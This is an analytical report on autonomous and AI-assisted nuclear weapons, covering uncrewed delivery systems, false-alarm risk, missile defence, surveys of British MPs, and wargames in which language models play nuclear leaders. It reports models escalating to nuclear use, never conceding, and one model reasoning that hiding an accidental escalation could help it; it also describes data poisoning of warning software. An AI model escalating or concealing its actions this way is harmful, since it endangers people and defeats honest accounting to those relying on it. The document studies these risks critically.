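| Idea | Best evidence now | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| B-21 flying nuclear missions without a crew | A stated wish for optional pilots, with no link to nuclear missions | A contract for uncrewed flight that covers nuclear weapons |
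| Chinese torpedo with a small reactor | A research paper | A contract for a prototype; a nuclear warhead would need separate evidence |
| Nuclear-armed swarm | Speculation | A written proposal from a defence ministry or a senior officer |
| American dead hand | Two articles by the same authors | A contract for software that can authorise a launch as well as detect one |
| Perimeter launching with no human decision | Conflicting memories of former officials, and a 1985 document that points the other way | Technical documents showing an automatic trigger in service, or a test with nobody at the reserve post |

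## Arguments about whether these weapons make nuclear war more likely

No state has used any of these weapons in a nuclear crisis, so arguments about their effect on the risk of war rest on reasoning, accidents with older systems, and what leaders have done when they feared for their forces. The risk depends heavily on how confident a state is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, because a state that expects to lose its weapons has a reason to use them early.

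### Weapons that could outlast an attack

The main argument for uncrewed nuclear weapons is that if they can stay hidden or in the air for longer than crewed ones, an attacker will destroy fewer of them, and leaders who know this can wait before deciding whether to launch. Horowitz and colleagues note that uncrewed aircraft have already flown for 80 hours, about twice as long as the longest B-2 missions. Aircraft themselves can keep flying for much longer if they are refuelled in flight. Two men set the record of 64 days in a Cessna in 1958 and 1959.

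Poseidon fits the argument fairly well, because it adds to Russia's ability to retaliate without adding much to its ability to disarm an enemy. Putin presented it as an answer to American missile defences, which cannot stop a torpedo, and it is too slow for a surprise attack on an enemy's missiles. Horowitz and colleagues still expect only a marginal gain, because a torpedo cannot reach command centres or missile fields far inland. That may understate its value, since a threat to a few coastal cities could be enough to deter an attack. A more serious weakness is that an enemy could eliminate all twelve torpedoes before launch by sinking two submarines, the Belgorod and the Khabarovsk, which can carry six each.

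### Why a weaker state might accept the danger

Commanders of nuclear forces must be able to fire whenever their leaders order it and must prevent any launch without an order. Measures that help with one often make the other harder. Horowitz and colleagues argue that a state's choice depends on which failure it fears more. A state that is confident it could retaliate after an attack gains little from extra speed or endurance, so it has little reason to risk an accident. But one that expects an attack to destroy its weapons or cut off its leaders may accept automated warning, uncrewed nuclear aircraft or torpedoes that choose their own targets, because it might otherwise be unable to retaliate.

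In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) still treats a state's confidence that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack as fundamental, and suggests that automation might appeal to North Korea or even Pakistan. Autocrats who distrust their own soldiers have another reason to want it. These states may also be among the least able to test complicated software, in which case the weapons would appeal most to governments that would struggle to make them safe.

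Russia does not fit this theory easily. It has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, spread over land, sea and air, yet it is building Poseidon. In 2012 a Russian air force general said the country could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s. The theory might still explain these choices if Russian leaders feel insecure because of American missile defences and conventional forces. But outsiders cannot measure how secure leaders feel, so this explanation would fit almost any choice Russia made.

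China is a better test. Its officials reportedly worry more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, which should make automation attractive. China is investing heavily in AI to help commanders detect and respond to an attack. It has also greatly enlarged its arsenal, and Horowitz notes that larger arsenals might reduce the need for dangerous uses of AI. If so, a treaty that cut a vulnerable state's warheads could make automation more tempting.

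### Tired crews and absent crews

Software might prevent some of the mistakes that people make when they are tired, angry or poorly trained. Automation has helped to make airliners much safer. But engineers can find and correct faults in airliners over tens of millions of flights a year, and they have no comparable experience of nuclear war.

Software can also fail in circumstances its designers never thought to test. In 2007, eight American F-22 fighters lost navigation and some communications because of a software fault as they crossed the International Date Line. Their pilots followed tanker aircraft back to Hawaii. An uncrewed bomber could have done the same only if someone had programmed it to handle that emergency.

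A crew can also refuse to attack. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire it and Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer on board, talked him out of it. People often cite this incident as a reason to keep crews on board, but the danger also came from the crew, because Moscow had not ordered an attack. An uncrewed vehicle that needed a coded order would not have fired. Crews can notice a wrong order or a faulty sensor, but they can also panic or disobey.

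The absence of a crew matters less for a torpedo like Russia's Poseidon than for a bomber, because ballistic missiles have no crew either. Poseidon's long journey is the bigger problem, since Russia might fail to recall it while negotiating an end to the war. Horowitz and colleagues calculate that launching it from near Bermuda instead of the edge of the Barents Sea would cut the trip to New York from 57 hours to about ten, but the submarine carrying it would first have to cross the Atlantic without being caught.

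### Hackers and false data

A weapon that can be recalled needs a receiver, which hackers could exploit. Removing the receiver makes recall impossible and still leaves the weapon vulnerable, because an attacker could corrupt its software during maintenance. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) cite Stuxnet, the American and Israeli computer attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear plant, as proof that disconnecting a system from the internet is not enough to protect it.

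The most frightening possibility is that a third country takes over a nuclear weapon and uses it to start a war between two others. This would be very hard, since the attacker would probably have to defeat the guidance system and any separate locks on the warhead. Disabling the weapon or sending it a false recall would be easier. The owner built the weapon to be confident in its second strike, and even suspecting that a rival could do either would damage that confidence.

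An enemy could also deceive the software without breaking into it. Small changes to an image can make an AI system misidentify what the image shows. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) discusses "data poisoning", which means tampering with the examples from which a system learns. Data poisoning may also endanger the attacker, because a state that wrongly believes it has poisoned its rival's warning software may take risks in a crisis.

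Horowitz replies that most militaries are unlikely to field uncrewed nuclear weapons that they cannot control, because they want their weapons to work and test them strictly. He admits that Russia is a large exception. Simple design is another protection. A Russian press report in 2016 suggested that the Poseidon torpedo might use AI to evade submarine hunters, but the analyst H. I. Sutton expects its route planning to be simple and therefore reliable. An enemy has few ways to deceive a torpedo that follows a stored route, though the torpedo may still fail to receive a recall order.

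### Whether uncertainty makes leaders careful

Horowitz suggests that AI might not increase the danger of nuclear war, because leaders who do not trust their own machines, or their rival's, may keep their forces further apart and take fewer risks. This depends on leaders on both sides recognising the uncertainty and wanting to reduce it.

A leader may instead use uncertainty as a threat. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined two climbers roped together, one of whom frightens the other by moving closer to the edge, where either might slip even though neither would jump on purpose. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automating a nuclear launch could make a threat more believable, because a machine would carry it out even if the result were disastrous. They compare this to a game of chicken in which a driver throws the steering wheel out of the car. The other driver then has a strong reason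 to swerve, but cannot do so if they have also thrown out their wheel.

The threat also fails if the rival does not know about it, and outsiders cannot see software. Horowitz and colleagues compare making an automatic threat that cannot be demonstrated to tearing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken without being able to throw it out of the window. The driver loses control of the car but gains nothing, because the other driver does not know.

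The hope that leaders will be cautious also depends on their doubting AI systems. Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little as it disappoints them, and finally about the right amount. States may field AI systems during the early period, which is the most dangerous.

The Soviet Union offers a real example of misplaced trust in a computer. Its intelligence service, the KGB, developed a program called VRYAN to compare Soviet and American strength and warn when a pre-emptive strike might be necessary. Officers tended to supply data that matched their leaders' fears, so the results seemed to confirm those fears. Because the leaders were uncertain about the enemy and trusted the program, it made them more afraid. It contributed to the alarm of 1983, when Moscow reportedly raised the readiness of some forces during a NATO exercise.

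### How small error rates add up

The risk of a mistaken launch depends on how reliably false alarms are caught. Suppose a warning system produces one serious false alarm every five years on average, a person or a program checks each alarm, and every false alarm that passes the check leads to a launch. The chance of at least one mistaken launch in *T* years is then 1 − e^(−*r*(1 − *c*)*T*), where *r* is the average number of false alarms per year (0.2 in this case) and *c* is the share that the check catches.

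About ten false alarms would occur over 50 years. A check that catches 99 per cent of them leaves about a 10 per cent chance of a mistaken launch, and one that catches 95 per cent leaves about a 39 per cent chance.

| Share of false alarms caught | Chance of a mistaken launch in 50 years, with one alarm every 5 years | The same, with one alarm every 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 10% | 4% |
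| 95% | 39% | 19% |
| 90% | 63% | 34% |

The five-year rate is an assumption, but it is close to the public record of the late Cold War and its aftermath. In November 1979 a training exercise appeared on American warning screens as a real attack, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced false reports of missiles. The Soviet satellite alarm followed in 1983, and in January 1995 Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile. These four alarms occurred within about 16 years. No equally serious case has become public since, so the average from 1979 to 2026 is about one every 12 years. Historians disagree about how close any of these alarms came to causing war, and governments may have concealed others.

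The calculation assumes that alarms occur at random, that the check is equally good each time, and that nothing else can stop a launch. A false alarm is more dangerous during a crisis than on a quiet day, because people already expect an attack. But the percentages may be much too high, because other sensors may contradict the alarm or a leader may decide not to fire. The danger also varies by country. SIPRI notes that Russia and the United States keep missiles ready to launch within minutes, while India typically stores its warheads apart from their launchers and would have longer to discover a mistake. The calculation leaves out real attacks that the system might miss and wars that a faster response might deter.

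Better software would help if it made fewer errors, but it could also make people less careful. Suppose a new system halves the number of false alarms, but the officers who check them come to trust it and catch 97 per cent instead of 99. The risk of a mistaken launch would rise by about half. In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot crews similarly trusted incorrect signals from an automated system and shot down two friendly aircraft, although people had the final say over each shot.

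Nobody can measure these error rates directly. People stopped all four known alarms from leading to war, but a check that fails half the time could also succeed four times in a row. As with the interceptors, proving 99 per cent reliability would take about 300 successes in a row, or 1,500 years at one alarm every five years. Engineers can simulate alarms much faster, but the Arms Control Association warns that software trained on simulations might mistake a conventional strike, or a single nuclear explosion meant as a demonstration, for the start of an all-out attack.

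### Drones that might be nuclear

If some drones carried nuclear warheads, a state under attack might have to decide whether an approaching drone carried one. The same problem already exists with other weapons. Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either nuclear or conventional warheads, and American B-2 bombers, which can carry nuclear weapons, also fly conventional missions. States have lived with this ambiguity for decades, which suggests that nuclear drones would worsen an existing problem rather than create a new one. States would face such decisions more often because drones are cheap and numerous, and armies send them where they would hesitate to send a bomber.

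Even an unarmed drone could cause alarm if it flew near nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association describes a crisis in which one side mistakes reconnaissance drones for attack drones, or in which a drone accidentally damages a missile launcher. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead it to use nuclear weapons. Ukraine has used drones, some of them AI-enabled, against Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar, and Russia has not responded with nuclear weapons. This is evidence of restraint, but Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to think a nuclear attack would follow. It might have thought so if the United States had carried out the same strikes.

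Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that AI-guided autonomous weapons could attack nuclear infrastructure and provoke retaliation, and writes that India launched "such an attack" during its 2025 conflict with Pakistan, another nuclear state. India struck an air base close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. But it has denied attacking nuclear sites, and there is no public evidence that software chose the target. The strike is better evidence that conventional weapons can come dangerously close to nuclear forces than that autonomy caused the danger.

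### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

AI could also weaken deterrence without being on board a nuclear weapon, by helping an attacker find submarines and missile trucks. The software would have to combine data from satellites, drones and underwater sensors fast enough for the attacker to destroy all the submarines and trucks before they fired.

Horowitz and colleagues think people exaggerate this danger. Some analysts imagine satellites passing over the roads every 24 minutes, with drones watching in between. Without the drones, a mobile launcher travelling at 40 km/h could be 16 km away by the next pass, anywhere in an area of about 800 square kilometres. If a warhead could disable launchers within 3 km, covering that area would take nearly 30 warheads. Launchers mostly keep to roads, which reduces the number, but the attacking missile's flight time increases it. The attacker would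 therefore need to track every launcher continuously while the defender used decoys and shot down drones.

Submarines are even harder to target. The hunters must detect an object, identify it as a missile submarine, locate it, and follow it until a weapon arrives, which may take hours or days. Small underwater drones have short-range sensors and limited batteries, and can send little data through water. Better AI will not remove most of these limits, because they are physical. But Horowitz and colleagues also mentioned that many vehicles are hard to control reliably, which is partly a software problem and probably a weaker objection now than it was in 2019.

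The size of a state's force matters as much as the technology. Suppose an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of sinking each submarine at sea, and each attempt is independent. The chance of sinking all of four submarines is 66 per cent, and few leaders would accept the remaining risk, about one in three, that at least one survives with all its missiles. Against a state that keeps a single submarine at sea, as Britain normally does, the chance of complete success is 90 per cent. A breakthrough in sensors that worked against every submarine would make the attempts less independent, and so make the larger fleet less safe.

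SIPRI reaches a similar conclusion about whole arsenals. It expects large and varied forces to remain fairly secure for now, and considers the smaller arsenals of India, North Korea and Pakistan more exposed. The Arms Control Association thinks mobile missiles will become vulnerable before submarines do. It suggests that a state alarmed by a demonstration of such tracking might put more warheads on missiles it could launch on warning. That response would make false alarms more dangerous even if the tracking worked less well than it appeared to.

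### Interceptors and the fear of losing retaliation

Opponents of space-based interceptors worry mainly that a country could combine them with a first strike. A limited defence works best against the few missiles left after such a strike, so Russia and China have a reason to plan for an American attack that the United States may never intend. In a joint statement on 8 May 2025, they accused the United States of seeking "overwhelming military superiority", according to CSIS's *Golden Dome for America*. The French institute Ifri (2026) also warns of a disrupted nuclear balance and a renewed arms race.

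Rivals can respond by building more missiles or by changing the ones they have. Stein, Lewis and Lair estimate in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) that Russia's Topol missile burns for about 186 seconds. The physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1990 that a missile with a lighter payload could burn for only 100 seconds. Faster-burning missiles would push the United States towards more automation, because delay would increase the number of interceptors needed more sharply. Releasing interceptors 45 seconds after a missile's launch instead of 15 would require about 1.5 times as many against the Topol, and about 2.4 times as many against a missile that burns for 100 seconds.

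A 15-second release would leave almost no time for a decision. Stein and colleagues warn that a system that fast might attack peaceful space launches or research rockets like the one that alarmed Russia in 1995. If fully automatic interceptors mistook one rocket in 1,000 for a missile, they would fire at a harmless rocket about once every three years at the present rate of launches to orbit. Advance notice of launches would prevent many of these mistakes.

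The interceptors could also become the first targets of a war. An attacker could open a gap for a few minutes by destroying only the interceptors within reach of a launch site, perhaps ten or twenty out of thousands if the system can engage ten missiles at once. Each side would then have a reason to strike early in space, since interceptors might also be able to attack satellites. However, an attack on the constellation would warn the United States that missiles might follow, which makes complete surprise harder.

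Attacks on early-warning satellites pose a related risk of a nuclear war that neither side wants. SIPRI points out that these satellites can also trigger missile defences. If a rival disabled one during a regional war, American commanders would have less information and might switch the interceptors to automatic in case a nuclear attack was coming. The rival would see the defences being readied and might conclude that the United States was about to strike.

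### The defenders' answer

In CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity*, Clayton Swope and Melissa Dalton argue the opposite. They say China and Russia are already expanding their forces and do not want a stable balance. China has tripled its nuclear arsenal since 2020, and Russia is fielding several new nuclear weapons. Swope and Dalton add that any weapon can serve attack or defence, and that rivals always look for ways to defeat new weapons, but that this did not lead the United States to give up stealth aircraft. They also argue that a shield would make an attacker less sure of success and would save lives if deterrence failed.

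The point about existing expansion is strong, because Golden Dome cannot have caused a Chinese build-up that began years before it. But older American defences may have contributed to it. Putin presented Poseidon as a response to those defences, although he may also have used them as an excuse for a weapon he wanted anyway. The comparison with stealth is weaker, because a rival can answer stealth aircraft with better radar, while the obvious answer to a missile shield is more nuclear missiles. CSIS concedes that China and Russia may develop weapons to get past the shield.

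A limited defence might also help after an accidental launch. If it could stop a single missile, a president would have less reason to retaliate before learning what had happened. This would require far fewer interceptors than a shield against China or Russia, and existing ground-based ones might be enough. This benefit therefore supports a small defence more than it supports the system in Trump's order.

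The two sides also disagree about what keeps the peace. Deaile's *Missile Defense Reimagined* examines Golden Dome through the theories of Schelling, Bernard Brodie and Herman Kahn, three founders of American nuclear strategy. Schelling held that the balance is stable only if neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back. Kahn thought that a country able to limit the damage to itself could make more believable threats on behalf of its allies. Swope and Dalton are closer to Kahn, since they want American superiority. If they are right about Chinese and Russian aims, restraint would not stop the build-up, but if they are wrong, superiority could frighten rivals who would otherwise have accepted a balance.

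Swope and Dalton also hope that Golden Dome will encourage new arms control talks. It had not by September 2026, when Kimball wrote that the Trump administration had failed to engage constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons since New START expired. Reagan's missile defence programme provides evidence for both sides. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, a sweeping agreement on nuclear cuts collapsed because Reagan rejected Mikhail Gorbachev's demand that he confine missile defence research to the laboratory. A year later Gorbachev dropped the demand and signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles.

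## Experiments with people and with language models

Researchers have used two kinds of experiment to study how automation might affect a nuclear crisis. In one, they ask people how their country should respond to an imaginary crisis. In the other, language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers.

### Why nuclear threats are hard to believe

Suppose one state threatens a second with a nuclear attack unless the second gives something up. The second state does better to yield if *p* × *D* > *V*, where *p* is the chance that the attack follows a refusal, *D* is the damage it would do, and *V* is the value of what the state would give up. If *D* is five times *V*, the state does better to yield once *p* exceeds 20 per cent.

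Against a state that can retaliate, *p* may be close to zero, because carrying out a nuclear threat would be suicidal. The threat may then fail, even though nuclear damage is so great that a small *p* might seem enough. In 1999 Pakistan sent troops into Indian-held Kashmir, apparently hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the change. India fought back, and the Pakistani forces withdrew. Automation might raise *p*, because nobody would have to decide to carry out the threat.

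The formula assumes that a state is safe once it yields, but an automated system might still fire by mistake. If *q* is the chance of that, yielding lowers the risk only from *p* to *q*, and the condition becomes (*p* − *q*) × *D* > *V*. Automation therefore gives the threatened state more reason to yield only if it raises *p* by more than it raises *q*.

### Three surveys in Britain

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable and more effective. They surveyed two samples of the British public and a group of members of parliament (MPs) about an imaginary crisis in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his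 forces in Estonia.

In one version of the story, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its early-warning sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and in the automated version the system was switched on. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line, and said whether Britain should cross it.

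The first survey randomly assigned each of 800 people to one of the two versions. The automated version stated outright that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz worried that this wording exaggerated the contrast, so they removed it from the second survey and from the one for MPs. The 117 MPs each read both versions, in random order, because there were too few of them to split into two groups.

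| Effect of automating the threat | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, October 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (38.5% and 39.1%) |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | Lower, but chance could explain it | About 9 points lower |
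| Belief that Russia might launch by mistake even if NATO held back | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (26.3% and 28.2%) |

Schwartz and Horowitz later wrote in War on the Rocks that the public's belief increased by over 13 points. That figure probably comes from the second survey, since the article mentions more than 1,000 citizens.

In the first survey, strong opposition to crossing the line rose from 10.9 per cent with the human-controlled threat to 20 per cent with the automated one. But 42 to 47 per cent of people still supported crossing it, depending on the version. Automation did not clearly make people see Russia as more threatening or want more military spending, perhaps because any explicit nuclear threat was already alarming.

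These results fit the formula less well than they first appear to. In the first survey, belief in a deliberate attack and belief in a mistaken one rose by about the same amount. The difference between *p* and *q* hardly changed, so yielding would have removed no more risk than before, yet people became more willing to yield. They may have reacted to the total danger, or assumed that Russia would switch the system off once NATO yielded.

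### What moved the members of parliament

The MPs' answers are harder to explain, because on average they did not find the automated threat more believable. Yet the nine-point difference represents about ten of the 117 MPs, who would defend Estonia against a human-controlled threat but not against an automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, since nobody can bargain with it, and that some yielded to avoid the worst outcome. They also suggest that an MP might find backing down easier to justify to voters after such an unprecedented threat.

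The survey's design is another possible explanation. The MPs saw both versions, so they could tell that the researchers were interested in automation, and some may have felt that their two answers should differ. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that found little sign of this problem in other surveys.

*Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a preprint of the same work, includes a comparison that makes automation look less important. Participants first read a version in which Putin vaguely warned NATO without mentioning nuclear weapons. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 per cent after this warning, 38.5 per cent after the explicit threat under human control, and 39.1 per cent after the automated one. In the first public survey, 35 per cent of people thought nuclear use was likely after the vague warning, and 56 per cent did after an explicit threat of either kind. With the MPs, at least,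 a leader could achieve most of the increase in the perceived risk of nuclear use by making the threat explicit, without handing the decision to a computer.

### Convincing an enemy that the machine is on

In a real crisis, the threatened state would not have the certainty that the surveys gave their participants. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that a state is unlikely to show an enemy the code of its launch system, because the enemy might find a weakness in it. A state could also bluff to get the benefits of automation without the risks. If people thought there was only a 30 per cent chance that the system was real, and the effect on belief shrank in proportion, the 12.3-point increase would fall to less than 4 points.

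Schwartz and Horowitz reply that even a modest chance of automation may worry an opponent. They expect claims of automation to be more believable from an autocrat who distrusts the army, or from a leader who is losing a war and may take desperate risks. This is plausible, but they did not test it, because none of the surveys varied how sure people could be that the system existed.

The surveys are good evidence that some leaders might be tempted to automate a launch order, or to pretend they had. They are weaker evidence about Poseidon, because the computer in the surveys' scenario attacks only if NATO acts, whereas a Poseidon already on its way would attack unless Russia recalled it. A survey could test that kind of threat by telling people that torpedoes were two days from the coast and varying how reliable the recall was.

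### Language models as national leaders

Experiments with language models date mostly from the past few years. In *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five language models in a wargame. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. Those models are now old. The best-known recent study is Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026).

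Payne, who works at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play one another. Each pair played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The games were between two imaginary superpowers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had 1,944 nuclear warheads, while the other had only 347 but a much larger army.

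On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended action, and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, which ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a score between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. The side that chose the higher-scoring action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

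Nine games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when the side holding more territory won. Six of these ended well before the deadline because one side won outright.

Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons against military targets in 95 per cent of the games, and threatened a strategic attack, such as one on cities, in 76 per cent. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. The only game without tactical nuclear strikes was GPT-5.2's against itself, which lasted 40 turns without either side going further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

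| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline | Reached "tactical use" or higher | Reached a strategic threat or higher | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |

The wins leave out the games that models played against themselves. The percentages include them and count both sides.

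GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between games with and without a deadline. It was restrained and lost every game against the other models when there was no deadline, but it reached the nuclear range in every game that had one, and won most of them. Payne suspects that training on human ratings had made the model reluctant to escalate and that it overcame this reluctance when defeat was certain, but has no access to OpenAI's training records to check.

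None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action they chose, returning all forces to where they had started, made up 6.9 per cent of actions. Nuclear threats and strikes rarely made an opponent back off. King's College London's *Shall we play a game*, a summary for general readers, says that opponents de-escalated 25 per cent of the time after tactical nuclear use. In the paper, that figure covers all nuclear-level actions, including threats. For actions in the tactical range or above, the paper's table gives 4 cases out of 28, or 14 per cent.

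### How far the rules produced the result

The 95 per cent figure is probably somewhat too high because Payne counted every action that scored 450 or more as tactical use, including two options, at 850 and 950, that only threaten an attack. Payne mentions three occasions on which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

Counting the games that included nuclear use also makes it look more common than it was from turn to turn. An average game had about 16 turns, so the two sides together made about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include it. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the online forum LessWrong, points out that even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear use or anything above it in at most 11 per cent of its actions.

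The critique mainly targets Payne's rule for accidents. Once a side had announced that it was considering nuclear weapons, or gone further, each of its actions had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more violent, and accidents never made an action milder. They happened 46 times and caused two of the three all-out wars. In one game, GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets" on turn 19 of 20, and the accident rule turned them into an attack on cities. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Payne says this too, but elsewhere says GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to reach that level, which the games do not show.

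The scoring is a more serious problem, because it rewarded escalation. A side that made a concession lost ground to any opponent that did not, and the published rules deducted military forces for nuclear strikes but included no penalty for civilian deaths. Some of the stories also encouraged escalation. According to one, the side that struck first would probably survive, and success required "decisive nuclear action". This makes it less surprising than Payne suggests that no model ever made a concession.

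The effect of deadlines is also uncertain, as Payne acknowledges, because the games with deadlines had different stories, several of them about national survival. The number of games is also small. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its twelve games against other models, it would have won all four or lost all four of the games without a deadline about 6 per cent of the time.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to drawing conclusions about human crises from such games. They argue that wargames exist to study how people make decisions under pressure, so a game between language models produces data only about language models. They also suggest that the models escalate because they learn from published writing, and the classic books on nuclear strategy contain much more about making threats than about accepting defeat. Governments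 add to the imbalance by exaggerating in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, while officials express their doubts in private.

### Later tests found less nuclear use

Nobody appears to have repeated Payne's tournament exactly, although the code is public. Several later studies examined related questions in different ways, and most found more restraint.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, simulated a crisis between two AI-played nuclear states with a long-running border dispute. Payne's results had led them to expect escalation. The two sides did stage nuclear demonstrations, but they avoided war. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes other AI simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and decisive victories were rare. By contrast, every game between different models in Payne's tournament produced a winner, which also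 suggests that results depend heavily on a game's rules.

The largest test is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of CSIS and the company Scale AI. It has 151 short scenarios, about half of them crises that might escalate. In the crises, the model advised a real nuclear-armed country and chose among five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, answered every version of every question five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

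Every model chose a nuclear attack in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers about escalation. A newer version of Claude, Sonnet 4.5, never chose one. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and attacks together made up between 8 and 23 per cent of each model's answers, with the lowest share from ERNIE and the highest from GLM, both Chinese models. Sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and raised a nuclear strike as an option increased this share by at most about 8 percentage points.

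This is compatible with Payne's results, because a model in the benchmark answers one question at a time, with no opponent, no score and no approaching defeat, and even in Payne's games GPT-5.2 was restrained until it faced a deadline. But the benchmark makes it hard to argue that language models choose nuclear weapons whatever the circumstances. Jensen and colleagues have no answers from human experts to the same questions, so it is unknown whether the models were more or less cautious than people would have been.

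### Answers that change when the question does not

The benchmark's most useful finding for anyone who might take a model's advice is that the answers were often inconsistent. A model answered each escalation question five times, and only the order of the options changed between runs. It gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

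The share of nuclear threats and attacks also depended on which country the model advised. Averaged across the models, it was 31 per cent for North Korea and about 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and a good adviser would take those into account.

A difference that depends on language is harder to defend. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which the model advises one of two states competing for resources. That state can win at once by launching a nuclear weapon, and the other cannot retaliate. The instructions do not mention civilians or ethics, and they are meant to be the same in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than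 when they reasoned in English.

These results are most relevant to software that would advise a leader during a crisis, as in the manual mode of the American dead-hand proposal. Lowther and McGiffin do not say that this software would use a language model. If it did, running the program again might produce different advice, but the president would probably see only one answer.

### Where the weapons come in

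None of the weapons described earlier is known to use a language model. A Poseidon torpedo that follows a stored route does not weigh threats or predict an opponent's moves, and an interceptor in orbit has to recognise a rocket within seconds from infrared measurements. Experiments in which a language model plays a national leader therefore do not show how often either weapon would fail. Engineers would learn more about the interceptor by testing its software on recordings of real launches, including harmless ones, and more about the torpedo by measuring how often a recall order reaches it at sea.

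The much-criticised accident rule is the part of Payne's study most relevant to these weapons. When an accident made an action more violent, only the side responsible knew that it was unintended. Russia would be in a similar position if a torpedo missed its recall order and exploded. The rules allowed a model to admit an accident in its public statement, but some models reasoned that keeping quiet could help them. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might think it willing to escalate unpredictably. A human leader might be more anxious to explain, because the other side could be about to retaliate.

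Researchers could study this with human players. One side would launch a torpedo, and the two sides would agree to a ceasefire while it was still at sea. The recall would fail in some games but not in others. When it failed, the attacked side would have to decide whether to believe that the explosion was an accident. Experienced officials would be the best players, but they are hard to recruit for more than a few games, which is one reason researchers turned to language models.

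## What treaties, laws and promises cover

No treaty in force bans a nuclear weapon for being autonomous. States have agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of certain places, such as orbit and the seabed. The United States and Russia also once limited how many nuclear weapons of certain kinds they could deploy, and several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear use. These rules cover only some of the weapons described above.

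### Nuclear weapons in orbit

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 binds the United States, Russia and China. Article IV bans placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth, installing them on the Moon or other celestial bodies, or stationing them in space in any other way. The article also bans military bases and weapons tests on celestial bodies, but not in orbit. The treaty therefore allows a conventional interceptor, a jammer or a cannon in orbit.

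Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty does not mention autonomy. It bans nuclear weapons in orbit, even those under complete human control, but not conventional ones that choose their own targets.

The Outer Space Treaty bans placing a nuclear weapon in orbit but not building one. If Sputnik-S exists and is in storage near Moscow, it is legal until it reaches orbit. Nuclear reactors are also legal in space (the Soviet Union launched more than 30), so a Russian satellite that used one to power a jammer would not violate Article IV. Any party can withdraw by giving a year's notice, which Russia has not publicly done.

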